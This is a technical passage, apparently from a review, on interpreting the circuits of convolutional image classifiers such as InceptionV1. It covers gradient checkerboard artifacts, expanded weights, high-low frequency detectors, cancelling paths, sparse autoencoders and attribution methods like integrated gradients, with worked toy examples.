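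Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the same pattern in generated images to transposed convolution, an operation that enlarges a grid by letting each unit add to a square of the next layer. These squares overlap unevenly whenever the kernel size is not a multiple of the stride. The backward pass through a convolution is also a transposed convolution, so the gradient has the same problem. In InceptionV1, the squares overlap unevenly at the first convolution, which has a 7×7 kernel and a stride of 2.

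Several strided steps can compound the effect. Two such average-pooling steps in a row turn an even gradient into a repeating pattern of 3/9, 2/9, 3/9, 1/9. The largest value is three times the smallest, or nine times in two dimensions. Convolutions with a stride of 1 between the steps can soften this pattern. A kernel that averages three neighbours turns 2/3 and 1/3 into 4/9 and 5/9, and one that averages two neighbours removes the alternation. How much a trained kernel softens the pattern depends on its weights.

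Max pooling interacts with the overlap in a less regular way. If two windows cover the activations 1, 2, 5, 2, 1 and share the middle position, the 5 is the maximum in both and receives a gradient of 2. If the image shifts so that the 5 falls in the middle of a single window, it receives a gradient of only 1. The early unit has the same activation in both cases, but its apparent influence halves because of its position on the grid. Odena and colleagues also saw a less organized high-frequency pattern alongside the checkerboard, and they suspected that max pooling caused it.

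The gradient can be uneven even when the windows cover every input position equally often, if the kernel's weights differ. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 2×2 kernel with stride 2, three weights of 1 and one of −1. Its windows don't overlap, so each input position is multiplied by only one of the four weights, and the gradient of the summed output is a repeating block of 1, 1, 1 and −1.

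### Cancelling the pattern

Since the pattern repeats with the stride, averaging over different offsets can cancel it. DeepDream, a feature visualization program that alters images to strengthen a network's responses, already used a version of this by applying the network at a different offset in each step. Odena and colleagues show that this reduced the artifacts.

Herdt and colleagues apply the idea inside the backward pass. They take the gradient that a strided convolution would normally send back, make copies shifted by one position down, across and diagonally, and average these with the original. In the one-dimensional pooling example, the alternating 2/3 and 1/3 become 1/2 everywhere. The block of 1, 1, 1 and −1 becomes 0.5 throughout. The averaging loses some spatial detail. If a single later unit has the one-dimensional weights 1 and −1 on two neighbouring inputs, averaging over the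 two offsets gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5 over three positions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also cancelled checkerboards after relaxing the max-pooling gradient, and Herdt and colleagues describe that paper's smoothing as a Gaussian blur.

They also tried changing the forward pass to run each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and average the outputs. This builds the even gradient into the network but also changes what the network computes. They tested it on ResNets, which are image classifiers with skip connections, with the first strided convolution unchanged. ResNet34's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 53.3%, and ResNet50's fell from 76.2% to 73.0%.

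Herdt and colleagues' third approach was to train a substitute for each strided convolution. The substitute is a 3×3 convolution, a smooth reduction in resolution and another 3×3 convolution, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points in every ImageNet model they tried. But matching outputs does not prove that the substitute uses its inputs in the same way, and they leave open whether explanations obtained with it apply to the original model.

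Leaving the checkerboard in can also be reasonable, because it is part of the network's true gradient and the network really is more sensitive to some positions than to their neighbours. Odena and colleagues attribute this difference to the arbitrary position of the grid. It is a nuisance when trying to find which visual feature excites a later unit, but smoothing it away introduces an error when predicting the effect of a small change to one particular early unit.

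### Measured effects on gradients and attributions

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed gradients backwards from a class score through ResNet50 and VGG16, a plain stack of convolutions and max pooling. At each layer they measured how much of the gradient consisted of high frequencies (rapid changes from one position to the next). This amount jumped at the downsampling steps. Untrained networks showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the architecture causes it.

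Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced high-frequency content in both ResNet and VGG16. In ResNet, average pooling also replaced strided convolutions, so the reduction cannot be attributed to pooling alone. VGG16 isolates the effect of pooling better because all its convolutions have a stride of 1. But its 2×2 pooling windows have a stride of 2 and do not overlap, so average pooling produces an even gradient, which it would not do in InceptionV1. Also in VGG16, max pooling added less high-frequency content with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, while increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

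Pooling may not be the only source of high frequencies in gradients. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) argues that taking a gradient amplifies them in any architecture. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still names pooling as the likely reason gradient attributions do poorly on convolutional networks, citing Muzellec and colleagues.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether cleaner gradients make better attributions. They filtered out high frequencies and scored the resulting pixel maps by insertion and deletion. Deletion removes pixels in order of attributed importance and measures how quickly the class probability falls. Insertion adds them to a blank or blurred image and measures how quickly the probability rises. Filtering raised the combined score for plain gradients on ResNet50 from 0.18 to 0.28. Some methods that already averaged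 many gradients did not improve, and the filter's cut-off had been tuned on the same score, though with different images.

Herdt and colleagues came closer to the present subject by attributing class scores to units in hidden layers. Changing the backward pass made the maps much smoother. To test faithfulness they used DeepLift, a method that compares activations with those for a baseline input, and averaged the results over the ImageNet models and hidden layers:

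| Change to strided convolutions | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass only | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward pass | −7.02% | +44.2% |
| Trained substitute | +2.14% | +11.8% |

The smoother maps did slightly better on insertion in two cases and worse on deletion in all three. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies more heavily on some pixels because of its strides. If so, the unsmoothed maps correctly highlight those pixels, and part of what looks like noise is information about the network.

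None of these experiments compares ordinary, average and proportional pooling gradients between two hidden layers, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports no measurement of how much its rule changed the results. The choice probably matters more for maps over positions than for totals per channel, because all three rules conserve the gradient within a window and differ mainly in where in the window they send it. Totals can still change, because contributions weight the gradient by activation and the effect of the kernels further back depends on position. A direct test would rank the early units under each rule, set the highest-ranked ones to zero and measure the change in the later unit.

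## What expanded weights showed in InceptionV1, and where they cancelled

The most thorough use of expanded weights in InceptionV1 is on fifteen units in mixed3a called high-low frequency detectors. Each one responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine texture (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurry (low spatial frequency). In photographs this often happens where a sharp foreground object meets an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives a microphone's latticework and the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird as examples. The units also fire where no object ends, such as at watermark text, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

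Schubert and colleagues checked this description with artificial images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the patterns' frequencies. Every detector preferred a limited range of angles, and together the detectors covered the full circle.

That did not explain where the preference for an angle comes from. Units in conv2d2 might already be sensitive to the direction of a texture change, so each detector would only need input from those with the right direction. Or conv2d2 might supply parts with no preferred direction, which each detector arranges differently in space. The weights suggested the second explanation. For unit 110 of mixed3a, most of the strong conv2d2 channels either excite on the left and inhibit on the right, or do the reverse. The other detectors used the same two groups of channels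 in different spatial arrangements. One group seemed to respond to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones.

### Reducing the weights to two factors

To test whether the two groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used the one-sided non-negative matrix factorization mentioned earlier. Put the expanded weights in a table with one row for each detector and offset, and one column for each early channel. A factorization with K components approximates this table as

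E[out, in, d] ≈ Σ S[out, d, k] · C[k, in], summed over k from 1 to K

C records how strongly each early channel belongs to component k, and S contains a small spatial map for each detector and component. Only C must be nonnegative.

Here is a made-up detector with two positions and four early channels:

```
          fine1  fine2  coarse1  coarse2
left:       6      3      -4       -2
right:     -6     -3       4        2
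```

Two components reproduce this table exactly. One groups the fine channels in the proportions 1 and 0.5, with a map of 6 on the left and −6 on the right. The other groups the coarse channels in the same proportions, with −4 on the left and 4 on the right. A mirror-image detector would add two rows with all the signs reversed, so only the maps would flip and the channel groups would stay the same.

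If C could have negative entries, a single component would be enough, with the channels in proportions 6, 3, −4 and −2 and a map of 1 and −1. Requiring C to be nonnegative splits this one axis, "more fine and less coarse", into two groups that researchers can visualize and test separately. So when the two maps are near mirror images, as they were in InceptionV1, the method is part of the reason there are two groups. But the method does not guarantee that the same two groups will fit detectors with different preferred angles.

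The factorization gave a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor, each using several channels. The five strongest conv2d2 channels have weights of 0.55 to 0.93 in the high-frequency factor and 0.34 to 0.44 in the low-frequency factor. Factorizing the expanded weights to conv2d1, one layer further back, gave a similar pair. At both layers, the high-frequency factor excites a detector where the low-frequency factor inhibits it, and vice versa.

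The conv2d1 result is a harder case for expanded weights, because each entry sums over paths through the channels of conv2d2. The clean factors suggest that most of the strong paths agree in sign, with fine-texture channels in conv2d1 mainly exciting fine-texture channels in conv2d2. If so, the expanded weights at least have the right sign, whichever of those paths are active.

Feature visualizations of the two factors looked like generic fine and coarse textures, but the factors might still have depended on particular patterns. To test this, Schubert and colleagues made single-frequency images, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it, and rotated them. Rotation had little effect on either factor. Averaged over all rotations, the high-frequency factor responded to high frequencies and the low-frequency factor to low ones.

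These tuning curves come from real activations, so they are good evidence of what the two groups of channels respond to. They are weaker evidence of how strongly the detectors depend on those groups. Silencing a group and measuring the detectors would test whether they depend on it as much as the expanded weights imply. A stronger test would be to rebuild the units by hand, as researchers did for curve detectors.

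Channel 181 of conv2d2 didn't fit the scheme neatly. It responds to a contrast between textures, so it already has some spatial structure. Its weights to unit 70 of mixed3a follow the map of the high-frequency factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. If unit 70 used the channel's spatial structure, the weights should instead form a positive stripe down the middle, where the texture changes. Schubert and colleagues suggest that channel 181 may simply respond more strongly to fine patterns.

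### Did the bottleneck produce the factors?

Schubert and colleagues caution that their factorization might only have recovered a structure that the architecture imposed. The detectors they show are in the 3×3 branch of mixed3a, which has a bottleneck of 96 channels. The expanded weights are therefore already a product of two smaller arrays, one that mixes channels and one that arranges the results in space, just as in the factorization.

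They accept that the bottleneck may partly explain why the factors are so clean, but reply that similar factors appear in networks without one. The bottleneck's size also weakens the objection. The published maps cover six detectors with 3×3 kernels, which give a table with 6 × 9 = 54 rows. Such a table can have at most 54 independent components, so a bottleneck of 96 channels doesn't limit the number further, let alone force it down to two. Training could still have gathered fine and coarse texture into a few bottleneck channels, which would make the factors easier to find.

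The comparison covered AlexNet (an image classifier from 2012), InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In all three, the factorization again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor with nearly mirror-image maps. The weights compared join layers with no other layer of weights between them, so no multiplication took place before the factorization. This answers the bottleneck objection well, but it also means the comparison provides little evidence about how reliable expanded weights are over longer distances.

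Schubert and colleagues also compared whole detectors across AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The detectors appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through each network, in families that covered all angles. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also contained some candidate detectors.

A similar arrangement exists in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network to predict the responses of visual neurons, used it to design images that should excite those neurons, and showed the images to the same mice. Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts, one preferring a fixed pattern and the other responding to any crop of a certain texture. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part preferred higher frequencies. They note the close parallel with high-low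 frequency detectors. This parallel supports the idea that such detectors are useful for finding boundaries, though the neurons may well combine their inputs differently.

### Absence of colour, and some unexplained patterns

Expanded weights can also reveal an effect that is hard to see in any single layer. Unit 208 of mixed3b responds to black-and-white content at the centre of its receptive field. Voss and colleagues show that its strongest weights come from several mixed3a units that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights back to conv2d2 shows the common effect of these connections, which is that colour at the centre inhibits unit 208.

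The method works well here because the paths agree in sign. Black-and-white detectors in mixed3a work mostly by inhibition, and almost all of their large weights are negative and come from colour-sensitive channels. A typical path to unit 208 is therefore a negative step followed by a positive one. The products are all negative, so they add up instead of cancelling.

The expanded weight gives only the largest possible effect. Colour can lower unit 208 through a black-and-white detector only while that detector is on. In a patch that is already colourful, the detector is off, so more colour makes no difference.

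When Voss and colleagues expanded weights over several layers, for example from unit 268 of mixed3b back to conv2d1, the resulting grids had smooth shapes that reminded them of electron orbitals. The shapes differ between units but are typically smooth, and the researchers cannot explain why.

Some of this pattern may be a by-product of the calculation. Each entry adds up many overlapping paths, which blurs the grid, and replacing max pooling with average pooling blurs it further. Blurring random numbers also produces smooth patches of positive and negative values. Computing the same weights in an untrained copy of InceptionV1 would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture alone.

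### A strong connection with a weight of zero

The clearest failure involves units that take input from high-low frequency detectors. Of the twenty mixed3b units with the strongest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. One of them, unit 345, responds to vertical boundaries. Edge, colour-contrast, line-end and high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line all excite it. A change in frequency is evidence of a boundary whichever side has the higher frequency, and the detectors for both directions excite unit 345 about equally.

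At a position just left of the line, a conv2d2 channel that responds to fine texture excites the detector for "fine on the left" and inhibits the detector for "fine on the right". Both detectors excite unit 345, so one path from the channel to the unit is positive, the other is negative, and their sum is close to zero. Voss and colleagues show this for channel 89 of conv2d2. It strongly influences the detectors that feed unit 345, but its expanded weights to unit 345 are nearly zero.

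The |x − y| network from the section on multiplying weights has the same structure. Let h be the response of a high-frequency unit on the left of the line and l the response of a low-frequency unit at the same place. Leaving out the right-hand side, the boundary detector computes

y = ReLU(h − l) + ReLU(l − h)

The first term stands for the "fine on the left" detector and the second for its mirror image.

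| | h | l | First term | Second term | y | Slope for h | Slope for l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture on the left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +1 | −1 |
| Coarse texture on the left | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 | +1 |
| Expanded weights | | | | | | 0 | 0 |

As before, the expanded weight from h is 0, but the true slope is +1 when h is larger than l and −1 when it is smaller. At h = l the function has a corner and no slope. If both detectors had a small negative bias, there would be a range around h = l where both are off and the slope is zero. A blank image would fall in that range, so running the unmodified network on one would not reveal the connection either.

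This kind of cancellation probably affects many units. Olah and colleagues describe a common pattern they call "unioning over cases", in which the network detects two cases separately and then combines them. In their main example, one set of units responds to dog heads facing left and another to dog heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other over several layers, and later units respond to both. An early feature that supports one case and opposes the other will connect to the later units through both positive and negative paths.

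Cancellation starts as early as conv2d1. Some of its units respond to an edge whichever side is darker, because they are excited by pairs of conv2d0 filters that are negatives of each other. Expanding such a unit's weights back to the pixels adds each filter to its own negative, so the unit may appear to respond to nothing.

Factorizing the weights doesn't necessarily help. Voss and colleagues note that applying the basic method to a boundary detector's incoming weights puts both directions of frequency change in the same component. That component is hard to analyse for the same reason as the unit itself.

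### Three proposed remedies

Voss and colleagues name three techniques that could deal with such cases but leave the details to a future article. One finds the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units, another takes the gradient on a particular example, and the third factors the gradients from many examples into a few major cases.

In the toy network, the largest achievable gradient from h is 1, which shows that h can excite y. The smallest is −1, so a researcher needs both extremes to find inhibition as well. Finding them in a real network is hard. Gradient ascent, the usual tool for designing an image, doesn't work directly because this gradient stays constant until some rectifier or pooling choice changes, then jumps. Checking every on/off pattern is also infeasible, since n intermediate units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, many of which cannot occur.

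Upper and lower limits are easier to get. The sum of all positive path strengths, P from the earlier section, is an upper limit, but it may be much too large because it includes paths that are never open together in any image. The largest gradient found in a collection of images is a lower limit. If the two limits are close, the gradient found is close to the largest possible.

A map of largest gradients can still mislead unless all its entries come from the same image. If a researcher finds the maximum separately for each position around unit 345, the map would be positive on both sides, because fine texture on the left excites the unit in some images and fine texture on the right excites it in others. But fine texture on both sides at once contains no change in frequency and wouldn't excite the unit by this route.

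The gradient on one example meets that condition. For an image with fine texture on the left, it gives +1 for h and −1 for l, which is exactly how the toy network behaves on that image. But all the signs reverse on an image with the finer texture on the right, so a researcher who looked at only one of the two images would mistake half of the unit's behaviour for all of it.

Using many examples would show both halves, as long as they aren't averaged first. If the two directions are equally common, the average slope for h is again zero. Factoring the gradients avoids this, but the constraint matters. The two rows of slopes in the table are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). A factorization with no restriction on signs would describe both with one component, used positively for one image and negatively for the other. Requiring each image to use components only in non-negative amounts separates the two cases.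 Here the constraint has to apply to the images, whereas in the study of high-low frequency detectors it applied to the channels.

Factoring many gradients seems the most useful of the three for a unit like 345, because it gives complete maps and separates opposite cases. But it also depends the most on the choice of images, and a case that is rare among them may not get its own component.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for ResNet classifiers. For each unit in the second-to-last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most, computed the contributions of units in the layer below as activation times gradient, and grouped the images by these contributions. One unit's images separated into "lipstick" and "boar" groups. To test the method more generally, they used CLIP, a model that represents similar images as nearby points, to compare the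 images. Images within a group were more alike than when they were grouped by activations alone.

PURE covers only one layer back and usually requires the number of groups in advance. Between two adjacent layers, the gradient before the final rectifier is the fixed weight, so only the activations vary from image to image. For unit 345 and conv2d2, the gradients also vary between images. In the toy network, h and l contribute 0.8 and −0.2 in the first case and −0.2 and 0.8 in the second, so the two cases would be easy to separate.

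*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) also clusters contributions from the layer below, but it determines the number of clusters from the data and builds the groups into the network. It divides the unit's incoming weights among several subunits. If an earlier unit matters clearly more for one cluster, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share it. The divided weights and biases add up to the original ones, so the network's outputs don't change.

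Such a split could also make expanded weights informative again. In the toy network, one subunit would receive ReLU(h − l) and the other ReLU(l − h). Their expanded weights from h would be +1 and −1, which still sum to zero but would now be visible separately.

### Units with several meanings

Unit 345 has a single clear meaning, even though two opposite patterns excite it. Polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated features, cause a different problem. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in mixed4c that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs, and has no equally pure car detector. The researchers call this superposition, and think it lets the network represent more features than it has units, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

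An expanded weight that passes through one of these units can connect wheels to a later dog detector. The path is real, but it is little help in understanding how the network recognizes dogs. Removing opposite signs or choosing better images won't fix this, because the intermediate unit is the wrong thing to label.

Sparse autoencoders offer another set of labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates the activations x at one position as

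x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · u_i, summed over all features i

where f_i(x) is the strength of feature i, u_i is its direction (a fixed combination of units) and b is a constant. In the most common version, training adds a penalty on feature strengths to the reconstruction error, which pushes most of them to zero.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this to the five layers from conv2d0 to mixed3b, with two to eight times as many features as units. Earlier researchers had found that mixed3b had no curve detector units for some orientations. When shown artificial curves at many angles, several of Gorton's features responded at these missing orientations.

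The autoencoder also split some confusing units into simpler features. Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose.

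Another example is unit 376 of mixed3b, one of the boundary detectors that high-low frequency detectors feed into. It responds more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

These results are examples, and Gorton does not claim to have shown how common they are. The mixed3a autoencoder also covered only the 3×3 branch, and the mixed3b autoencoder only the 5×5 branch. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. The features found in a single branch are still valid, but this approach misses others.

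Expanded weights can connect such features in place of units. If e_i holds the weights with which the autoencoder reads later feature i from its layer, the connection from earlier feature j at offset d is

Σ e_i[out] · E[out, in, d] · u_j[in], summed over out and in

This extends Olah and colleagues' rule for combinations of units in adjacent layers. It also adds an approximation by omitting the later layer's rectifiers, which act on single units before the autoencoder combines them. Voss and colleagues raise the same problem with factors of weights, which no longer align with the activation functions.

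Better features would not prevent cancellation either. There is no reason for a sparse autoencoder to split a boundary detector into "fine on the left" and "fine on the right" if later layers use both in the same way. A general boundary feature of the kind Gorton found could therefore have the same misleading zeros in its expanded weights as unit 345.

A later method might help find such features automatically. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a single set of features to predict how mixed3b responds to an image and to rotated and mirrored copies of it, 32 versions in all. Related features formed clearer families than they did with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The method also showed which rotations leave a feature unchanged, such as half a turn for a line feature and a full turn for curve features. A boundary feature that ignores which side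 is finer should also be unchanged after half a turn, so this property could be a sign that expanded weights may cancel.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the work to the later layers mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position, so they need no sparsity penalty. In one circuit, mixed4b features for animals facing left and animals facing right both led to a mixed4c feature for animal faces. That feature led to mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs.

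This looks like another union over cases, but Bozoukov traced it by changing activations rather than by using weights. Bozoukov removed the activation most closely related to a feature, found the position in the next layer that changed the most, and matched that change to a feature there. Because each measurement came from a real image, the effects of left-facing and right-facing animals could not cancel in a sum. However, the evidence covers only a handful of circuits, and the autoencoders only approximate the activations they describe. Bağcı and colleagues cite such approximation errors as the main reason to split units exactly.

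## Effective weights for a single image

If the rectifier and pooling switches are fixed at their settings for one image, the computation between two layers of a convolutional network becomes an affine function, whose coefficients are the local effective weights. These weights apply only to that image and others with the same switch settings, but for those images they account for the later unit's value exactly, which expanded weights rarely do.

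### The exact sum

Once an image has set a rectifier's switch, the rectifier only multiplies its input by 1 or 0. Max pooling works in much the same way. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) expresses the larger of two numbers as a product with (1, 0) when the first is larger and with (0, 1) when the second is. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) gives affine forms for convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and batch normalization too. A stack of affine functions is again affine, so on a given image

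u = Σ w[c, p] · h_c(p) + Σ v_j · b_j

Here u is the later unit's value before its own rectifier, and h_c(p) is the activation of earlier channel c at position p. The local effective weight w[c, p] is the total strength of all open paths from that earlier unit to u, and w[c, p] · h_c(p) is the earlier unit's contribution. The second sum is the bias term. It covers every bias b_j that the network adds after the earlier layer, and v_j is the rate at which u changes with b_j.

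A small network shows the difference from expanded weights:

```
z1 = ReLU(h1 - h2 + 1)
z2 = ReLU(h2 - h1)
u  = 2*z1 - 3*z2
```

Suppose h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 for an image. The first rectifier receives 2 and is on, and the second receives −1 and is off, so u = 2(h1 − h2 + 1) = 2h1 − 2h2 + 2. The local effective weights are (2, −2), and the contributions are 4 and −2. Adding the bias term of 2 gives u = 4.

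The expanded weights include both paths, so the weight is 2·1 − 3·(−1) = 5 for h1 and −5 for h2. With the same bias term, the output would be 5·2 − 5·1 + 2 = 7. The extra 3 comes from z2, which is 0 in the real network but −1 in the linearized one.

Other images set the switches differently:

| h1, h2 | Rectifiers on | Local weights | Contributions | Bias term | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | first | 2, −2 | 4, −2 | 2 | 4 |
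| 1, 1.5 | both | 5, −5 | 5, −7.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 1, 3 | second | 3, −3 | 3, −9 | 0 | −6 |

The expanded weights are right only in the middle row. The bias term also varies, because a bias behind a closed rectifier has no effect on u.

The ordinary, unmodified gradient of u gives all the local weights in one backward pass, because a small enough change to the earlier layer doesn't flip any switches. With a relaxed pooling gradient, the sum might no longer equal u.

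The bias term is what remains of u after subtracting the contributions. It is also the value of u when zeros are fed through the network with its switches still frozen, as *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes. In the example, this makes the first rectifier's input 1 and gives u = 2. The paper reports a numerical check of the whole identity, with relative errors of around one part in 10¹⁵, which is the computer's rounding error. Dropout, which randomly sets units to zero during training, has to be off for this check, since each pass would otherwise zero different units.

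In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove the identity for a network's output and its input pixels. Without biases, multiplying the image by a positive number k multiplies the output by k. Differentiating with respect to k shows that the output equals the sum of each pixel's value times its gradient. They treat each bias as one more input. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) starts the sum at any hidden layer instead of the pixels.

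*AdjointBackMapV2* (Wan and Choe, 2021) changes the target instead, reconstructing the value of any unit in the network before its activation function. The proof covers networks with shortcuts, concatenated branches and kernels of several sizes, but not smooth activation functions such as tanh. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, the reconstruction error was close to zero in every layer. Together, the two extensions give the layer-to-layer sum above.

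Grabska-Barwińska notes that InceptionV1 uses local response normalization, which divides each activation by a number computed from nearby channels. This one operation makes the sum inexact. With InceptionV1's settings, the divisor stays close to √2 for small activations and grows for large ones. Fixing the divisor at its value for the image restores the exact sum, but the weights then differ slightly from the ordinary gradient.

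### How much the biases matter

Without the bias terms, a layer's contributions may add up to something far from u. Grabska-Barwińska ran a photograph of a gazelle through VGG-16, which gave the gazelle class a score of 23.7. The contributions of any one layer plus the bias terms of all later layers add up to this score. In ResNet-50 the gazelle score was 18.3, yet in many layers the contributions summed to a negative number.

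Grabska-Barwińska suspects that the signs flip because a network with biases can represent a quantity by its inverse, such as 10 − x instead of x. Suppose a hidden unit computes 10 − x and a later unit subtracts that from 10 to recover x. If x is 2, the hidden unit outputs 8 and contributes −8 to the later unit, whose bias adds 10. A ranking by contribution would list the hidden unit as a strong inhibitor, but most of the −8 is an offset that the bias cancels.

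To see how far real networks rely on biases, Grabska-Barwińska set them all to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. InceptionV1 and VGG-16 each lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The networks whose accuracy collapsed all used batch normalization, which acts as an additional bias on each channel. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. When Grabska-Barwińska gradually reduced ResNet-50's biases to zero while retraining it, the network kept over 99% of its performance. In the retrained network, every layer's contributions added up to the gazelle score, which was now 20.2.

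This result supports reading contributions in InceptionV1, but the test measured only class predictions. A hidden unit's activation may depend on its biases much more than the final classification does, for example if a negative bias keeps the unit at zero unless several inputs activate it together. It therefore makes sense to report the bias term alongside the contributions.

### Totals by channel and by position

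A later unit can have tens of thousands of contributions, one for each earlier unit in its receptive field. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds them up over all positions in each channel to show which detectors mattered, and over all channels at each position to show which parts of the image mattered. When the user points at a position in one hidden layer, the paper's interface uses the position totals to mask the other layers according to how strongly their positions are connected to the selected one.

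Either total can hide a strong connection. Take two channels and two positions, with these made-up contributions to a later unit:

| | Left | Right | Channel total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Channel B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Position total | 6 | −4 | 2 |

The channel totals suggest that only B matters. The position totals suggest that the left side supports the unit and the right side opposes it, but they don't indicate that A is the reason. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that both kinds of total can miss important information, while there are too many single units to inspect.

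As a compromise, the article factorizes a layer's activations on one image into a few groups, each a combination of channels and positions. To make the groups in different layers compatible, it splits each activation into parts, in proportion to the absolute value of its attribution to each group in the other layer, and then factorizes the parts. A channel that supports one group on the left of the image and a different one on the right can then belong to two groups. The groups must be recomputed for each image, and the article expresses doubt that this is the best way to define compatibility.

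### What one gradient leaves out

The exact sum describes a unit's current value, but its terms don't always predict how that value would change if an input were removed. In the earlier network with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, h1 contributes 4 to u, but setting h1 to zero lowers u by 7, from 4 to −3. Closing the path through z1 accounts for 4 of the 7. The other 3 come from z2, which was off on the original image, and so absent from the gradient, but turns on when h1 is removed. The prediction for h2 is correct, since removing h2 leaves z2 off and raises u by 2.

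In the extreme case, a unit that determines the output gets a contribution of zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an example with a hidden unit y = 2x and an output z = min(y, 1). At x = 1, y is 2 and the slope of z with respect to y is zero. Activation times gradient is therefore zero, although z is 1 and would be 0 if y were 0.

Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the same kind of function in the form 1 − ReLU(1 − y). When y = 2, the ReLU outputs zero, so the affine sum attributes the entire output to the bias of 1. This attribution is arithmetically correct, and they prefer it because it needs no baseline, but it probably won't help someone who wants to know whether the hidden unit matters.

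### Averaging gradients along a path

Sundararajan and Yan had proposed a remedy with Ankur Taly the year before. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, as Liu and colleagues did for whole paths. For an output F, an input x and a baseline x′, such as a black image, the attribution of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, for α from 0 to 1

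If y is the input in the saturated example and grows from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope of 0.5, multiplied by the change of 2 in y, gives y an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

The attributions depend on the baseline. In the two-rectifier network, z2 stays off along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the attributions are 4 and −2, the same as the contributions. On the line from (0, 1) to (2, 1), z2 is on for the first half. The slope for h1 is therefore 5 for the first half and 2 for the second, an average of 3.5. This gives h1 an attribution of 7, which equals the effect of setting h1 to zero.

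Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden units. The conductance of a hidden unit h is the part of integrated gradients that flows through it:

Cond(h) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i) dα, summed over all pixels i

They needed custom gradient operations to compute this and found that it scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the formula simplifies. Summed over the pixels, (x_i − x′_i) · ∂h/∂x_i is just the rate at which h changes as the baseline turns into the image. In practice, conductance is then a sum over n steps:

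Cond(h) ≈ Σ (∂F/∂h at step k) · (h at step k − h at step k − 1)

Each step takes one ordinary backward pass for all the units in a layer together.

The line is straight in image space, but the hidden activations along it can follow a curve. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that an activation may rise and then fall. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, distinguish this from a second extension, which draws a straight line between the two sets of hidden activations. The second is simpler, but it may pass through combinations of activations that no image can produce.

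The choice of path can change the attributions considerably. In the two-rectifier network, the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives h1 an attribution of 4 and h2 an attribution of −2. If the activations instead go from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and then to (2, 1), h1 gets about 6.7 and h2 about −4.7. Both pairs add up to 2, the change in u, so completeness does not help to choose between them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises this path dependence as a possible flaw in attribution in general. According to the paper, it is not a problem between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear, and it does not dominate between more distant layers either. The paper cites experience with the interface as support but reports no measurements.

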